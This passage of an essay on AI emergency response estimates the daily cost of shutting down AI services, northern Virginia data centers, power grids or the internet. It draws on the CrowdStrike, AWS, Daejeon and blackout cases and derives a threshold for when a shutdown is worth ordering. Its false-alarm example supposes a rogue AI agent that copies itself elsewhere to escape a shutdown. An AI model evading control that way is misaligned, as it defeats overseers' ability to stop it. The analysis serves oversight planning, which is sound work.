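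Sales understate what users would lose, because people usually buy a service only if it is worth more to them than its price. A $20 monthly subscription costs about 67 cents a day. If it saves half an hour a day for an office worker whose time is worth $40 an hour, a day without it costs $20 in lost time, or 30 times the daily price. Sales figures also leave out the losses of people who use a free version.

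Counting every interrupted task as lost would overstate the damage, because people can do much of the work later. If the same worker can postpone three-quarters of the tasks at no cost, the loss falls to $5, still more than seven times the price. A programmer may barely notice a two-hour interruption, but the people who were using Anthropic's models to defend computer networks in June couldn't postpone their work, because attacks could continue in the meantime.

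Any estimate of users' total losses as a multiple of what they pay is a guess. If the multiple is between one and ten, shutting down OpenAI's and Anthropic's services would cost roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a day. Shutting down every American AI service would cost more, since Google, Meta and others run AI inside products such as search engines and social networks.

### What else runs on the same machines

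Three accidents show what can happen when a failure stops computers that many organizations depend on.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but most of them ran critical operations, according to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Outage Leads to Estimated Financial Loss of $5.4 Billion*. The failure grounded planes, closed businesses and took days to fix.

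Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* puts the direct loss from the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of the 500, including every airline, had disruptions, and the affected companies lost an average of $43.6 million, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Health care lost the most, $1.94 billion, followed by banking with $1.15 billion (CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*). The total also excludes smaller companies, governments and most of the world outside the United States.

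The Amazon outage of October 20, 2025, is the closest precedent for losing data centers in northern Virginia. Amazon's system for looking up the addresses of its own computers failed in its largest cloud region. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) describes a severe phase of 2 hours and 36 minutes, when core services were largely unavailable, and a milder phase of 7.5 hours, when customers had trouble starting new machines. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) puts the whole outage at 15 hours. The outage disrupted payments on Venmo, rides on Lyft, video calls on Zoom and orders at McDonald's.

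Customers elsewhere had problems too, because many of Amazon's worldwide services rely on Virginia for tasks such as checking logins. About 30% of the more than 7,000 online services that Parametrix monitors had some disruption. The company estimates that US businesses lost $500 million to $650 million, and says the damage was reduced because the worst phase came at night in the United States.

Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, so it has a commercial interest in large estimates. Estimates of insured losses can't replace its figures, because they count only what policies pay, and many policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage. Gorelick (2024) reported that most of the CrowdStrike loss was uninsured. For the Amazon outage, the analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million, and Claims Journal's *CyberCube Puts Insured Loss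 Estimate From AWS Outage Around $40M* (2025) used a figure near the low end in its headline.

South Korea's accident did much less financial damage but took far longer to repair. On September 26, 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon stopped 709 public information systems. The outage disrupted mobile identity cards, postal services, the main government website and the system for booking cremations, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Officials also lost 858 terabytes of work files that had no backup.

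The center first put the damage at 59.7 billion won ($44.4 million). State auditors later raised it to 351.1 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). That is about $260 million at the same exchange rate. Of the auditors' figure, only 101.7 billion won was direct damage, such as lost buildings and equipment, according to *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공* (김, 2026). The other 71% covered lost data, officials' lost working time and the public's wasted time. An owner who counts only its own repair bill can therefore miss most of the cost.

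| Accident | What stopped | Estimated loss | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion, large US companies only | Days |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Many services in one cloud region | $500 million to $650 million, US companies only | 10 to 15 hours |
| South Korea, September 2025 | 709 government systems | About $260 million | 95 days |

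Recovery from a planned shutdown should be much faster than recovery from the Daejeon fire, because no equipment should be destroyed. But poor planning also delayed the recovery in Daejeon. The center had no target times for restoring its systems, and staff started with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important services. As a result, 12 of the 58 top-priority systems took more than three weeks to return (Financial News' *BAI* (2026)). A government that turned off a shared building without first listing which services to restart first could face similar delays.

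### Putting a price on a blackout

Grid planners estimate the cost of a blackout using the value of lost load, the average loss to customers for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity they want but can't get. They may estimate this value by surveying customers about what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by dividing an economy's output by the electricity it uses. Regional estimates are commonly between about $5,000 and $35,000 per MWh, dozens to hundreds of times the normal price of electricity.

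Spain's 2025 blackout allows a rough check. The hourly restoration figures imply that the country lost the equivalent of about ten hours of its full demand, or 260,000 MWh. The main Spanish employers' federation, CEOE, estimated the economic loss at €1.6 billion. That is about €6,200 per MWh, near the bottom of the usual range.

The three best-known recent blackouts had very different costs:

| Blackout | Estimated cost | Estimated deaths |
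|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada, 2003 | $4 billion to $10 billion in the US alone | About 90 in New York City alone |
| Texas, 2021 | $80 billion to $130 billion, including storm damage | 246 by the official count, perhaps 700 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | €1.6 billion to €4.5 billion | About eight in news reports |

The US cost of the 2003 blackout comes from the joint US-Canadian inquiry, which also reported that Canada lost 18.9 million working hours. The public health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later compared the number of deaths in New York during the blackout with the number expected at that time of year. This method includes many deaths that official counts miss, such as that of a heart patient who dies after climbing the stairs of a tall building.

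The Texas blackout lasted about 70 hours during a severe freeze. Most of the people in the official count died of cold. BuzzFeed News estimated the higher figure from excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. The cost estimate, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, is much larger than one based on the value of lost load. Texas cut at most 20,000 MW at any moment, so customers lost no more than 1.4 million MWh. Even at $9,000 per MWh, the state's maximum wholesale price at the time, that comes to less than $13 billion. Much of the difference is damage from the freeze, such as burst pipes, and some of that damage would have happened even with the power on. But the value of lost load is also a poor measure for long blackouts, because going without heat is far more dangerous on the third night than in the first hour.

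The Iberian blackout happened on a mild spring day, and most people had power again by the next morning. Some of the deaths resulted from how people coped with the outage, including those of three members of one family in Galicia who died from generator fumes. The higher cost estimate in the table comes from RBC, a Canadian bank.

Anyone ordering a deliberate blackout would need to check the weather forecast first, because the same outage could kill a few people in April but hundreds in a February freeze or a July heat wave.

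Dominion Energy's service area, which includes northern Virginia's data centers, was using about 17,600 MW when the mass disconnection of July 2026 began. At that level, a full day without power would cost:

17,600 MW × 24 hours × $5,000 to $35,000 per MWh = $2.1 billion to $14.8 billion

This leaves out deaths and the days it might take to restore power fully.

### Putting a price on an internet shutdown

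The best-known estimate of the cost of Egypt's 2011 shutdown is $90 million, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Egypt's telephone and internet companies were losing about $18 million a day in revenue, and the OECD multiplied that by five days. *The economic impact of shutting down Internet and mobile phone services*, a blog post by Werthein (2011), reproduces the OECD's note.

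The OECD called this figure a minimum because it left out every business that merely used the internet. Egypt's outsourcing firms, for example, earned about $3 million each working day from customers abroad. The figure also left out losses from online shopping, tourism and investors who might now avoid the country. Some of those losses would be hard to separate from the effects of the uprising itself.

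Later estimates try to cover the whole economy. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, examined 81 disruptions in 19 countries. For a national shutdown, the method takes the part of gross domestic product (GDP) that comes from the internet and scales it by the length of the shutdown. It then adds 1.54 times as much again for effects on other businesses:

cost = yearly GDP × (days offline ÷ 365) × internet's share of GDP × 2.54

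For Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown, the formula gives $75 million a day, using a GDP of about $219 billion and West's average internet share for developing countries, 4.9%. This daily estimate is four times the OECD's figure for the same shutdown.

The extra 1.54 comes from a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. That is weak support for assuming that those other jobs produce nothing while the internet is off. The formula also makes every hour cost the same, although people can postpone a purchase for an hour much more easily than for a week. However, West leaves out lost tax revenue and damage to investors' confidence, which would raise the total, and considers the results conservative.

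NetBlocks, a group that monitors the internet, offers an online calculator that builds on West's method and a similar one for Africa, according to Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. In *Net Loss*, Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) argue that these methods may overestimate the cost because they don't account for other things that may reduce output at the same time. Governments often shut down the internet during protests, coups and wars, which also hurt the economy. Tagat and colleagues also note that the calculator's data were last updated in 2021 and that no document fully explains its method.

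Their own approach compares 92 countries statistically and finds an average cost of $86.58 per person for each additional day. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove cause and effect with such data. The average also gives strange results for particular countries. For Egypt's 83 million people, it would come to $7.2 billion a day, several times what the country produced in a day. The average may reflect lasting damage to growth, but it probably also includes some of the harm from the unrest.

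Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook paid for, gives much lower estimates, based on research into how internet access raises output over the long run. In its example of a wealthy, well-connected country, a shutdown costs 1.9% of GDP for each day offline. Deloitte warns that even this may be too high for a very short shutdown.

The three methods give these results for the United States, with a GDP of roughly $31 trillion and 340 million people:

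| Method | Cost of one day offline | Share of that day's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | $1.6 billion | 1.9% |
| West, with the internet at 6% of GDP | $13 billion | 15% |
| Tagat and colleagues | $29 billion | 35% |

The lowest figure seems too low today, because the Amazon outage cost American companies at least $500 million in 15 hours and affected only part of one company's cloud. The highest figure isn't absurd for a country where card payments, deliveries and most phone calls depend on internet technology. None of these methods estimates deaths, although people would have trouble calling an ambulance if the telephones failed too.

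### The daily costs side by side

Northern Virginia is the hardest case to estimate. If the Amazon outage's losses had continued at the same hourly rate for a full day, they would have reached $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion. Cutting off the whole region would cost more, because other companies also have data centers there and the Amazon outage left many machines working. An upper figure of $10 billion allows for this, but it is only a guess.

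| What stops | Cost per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One very large AI site | $20 million to $70 million | Rent on the idle chips |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's services | $0.3 billion to $3 billion | One to ten times sales |
| All data centers in northern Virginia | $1 billion to $10 billion | The Amazon outage, scaled up |
| A regional grid the size of Dominion's | $2 billion to $15 billion | Value of lost load |
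| The US internet | $2 billion to $30 billion | Three published methods |

The ranges overlap, so it's unclear whether a day without northern Virginia's data centers would cost more than a day without its electricity. Stopping one AI site (the top row) would cost less than a quarter as much as any of the wider measures, provided that no one else uses the building.

The most expensive measures are also poor at stopping AI, so they could cost society billions of dollars a day while the dangerous system kept running.

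These costs are for a single day, and the total does not grow in proportion to the length of the shutdown. The first hours cost little because people can wait. Costs then rise as shops run out of stock and hospitals run out of fuel, and they continue after the order ends, until services return to normal. Lost files or spoiled medicine can add a permanent loss.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

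An official who receives an alarm has to compare a certain cost with an uncertain benefit. Let p be the chance that the alarm is true, e the chance that the shutdown works, L the loss it would prevent and C its full cost. Without a shutdown, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − e) × L, plus C. The shutdown is therefore worthwhile if:

p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the lowest probability at which the official should act:

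p > C ÷ (e × L)

The comparison should include both the deaths a blackout might cause and the deaths it might prevent. The US Department of Transportation values each prevented death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that value, the 246 deaths in the official Texas count would add about $3 billion to C. People who would rather not put a price on lives still have to weigh the deaths caused against those prevented.

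A small, short pause can be worthwhile even if the alarm is very unlikely to be true. Suppose an AI company stops a training run on 200,000 chips for two hours, and each chip costs $2 an hour. The pause wastes $800,000. If a true alarm means a $100 million break-in, and the pause has a 90% chance of preventing it, then pausing is worthwhile whenever the alarm has at least a 0.9% chance of being true. OpenAI's rule of pausing any activity that staff can't clear within 30 minutes makes sense on these numbers.

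### A false alarm in northern Virginia

Alarms about rare events are usually false, even if the monitor is good. Suppose an emergency occurs on one day in 1,000, and the monitor catches 99% of emergencies but raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days it would raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be true.

Now suppose such an alarm suggests that an agent somewhere in northern Virginia is about to do $10 billion of damage. Shutting down all the region's data centers for a day would cost $3 billion and have a 60% chance of stopping it. The official should act only if the alarm is at least 50% likely to be true:

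$3 billion ÷ (0.6 × $10 billion) = 50%

At 9%, the expected benefit is $540 million, less than a fifth of the $3 billion cost. The order would most likely produce no benefit.

A narrow action could still be a good idea. If investigators suspend one account and isolate a few suspected racks, at a cost of $20 million and with a 40% chance of success, the threshold falls to 0.5%. The official should do this at once, even though the alarm is probably false. If the attack begins anyway, the alarm was true, and a regional shutdown may be justified.

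Waiting for more evidence can make a shutdown less likely to succeed, because the agent may use the time to copy itself elsewhere. If the chance of success falls from 60% to 20% while investigators check the alarm, the threshold for the regional shutdown rises to 150%, so even certainty that the alarm is real would not justify it.

The rule is least reliable when L is enormous. If an AI could cause $100 trillion of damage, a worldwide shutdown that cost $1 trillion and had a 50% chance of working would be worthwhile if the probability of that damage were at least 2%. If the shutdown had only a 1% chance of working, it would be worthwhile only if the damage were certain. Nobody knows which chance of success is closer to the truth for the last resorts that Vermeer examined. Gruetzemacher reserves the shutdown of critical infrastructure, with "catastrophic collateral damage", for the most severe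 of three classes of incident, where the alternative could be human extinction.

### How preparation changes the threshold

Preparation can lower C or raise e. In the northern Virginia example, suppose that essential services had tested backups in other states, which cut the cost of a one-day shutdown to $1.2 billion. Suppose also that officials had a complete list of sites and had rehearsed the order, which raised the chance of success to 90%:

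| Preparation | Cost | Chance of success | Lowest probability that justifies a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | 60% | 50% |
| Complete list and rehearsals | $3 billion | 90% | 33% |
| Tested backups | $1.2 billion | 60% | 20% |
| Both | $1.2 billion | 90% | 13% |

With both, the 9% alarm still wouldn't justify a regional shutdown, but officials would need only a little more evidence to act.

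Before the fire, only 54 of South Korea's 709 government systems had a disaster recovery system, and staff used just seven of those in the recovery. Another 237 systems kept their original data and the backup in the same computer room. In October 2026 the government announced a plan to restore its most important systems within an hour of a disaster (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*).

AI companies can also reduce the disruption to their customers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on fallback options before any incident and writing the possibility of a shutdown into contracts. They also suggest exempting approved, safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, from some restrictions. Exemptions work if the danger comes from certain users. If the model itself is out of control, even hospitals have to lose access, so they need another model or a way to work without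 one. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) advises every organization to have a plan for a shutdown.

These measures cost money even if no shutdown happens. For the year after the fire, South Korea's parliament approved 392.4 billion won for recovery systems, new equipment and moving the aging data center, which is more than the auditors' estimate of the fire's total cost. In the Virginia example, backups would save $1.8 billion per shutdown, so a 2% chance of a shutdown each year would justify spending only $36 million a year on them. The case for backups is much stronger when you also count their help after fires, storms and software failures.

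A lower threshold also justifies officials in acting on weaker alarms, so more false alarms would end in a shutdown. The people who paid for these shutdowns would often not be the ones who ordered them. A developer that decides alone will count its own lost sales and may ignore most of the harm to others. If it expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage its model causes but the whole cost of the shutdown, it will wait for evidence ten times as strong as the rule requires. An official who orders someone else's machines off is tempted to act too readily, because the company and its users bear the cost. A law that made developers pay for damage they could have stopped, and made the government compensate firms for mistaken orders, would bring both closer to weighing the full values of L and C.
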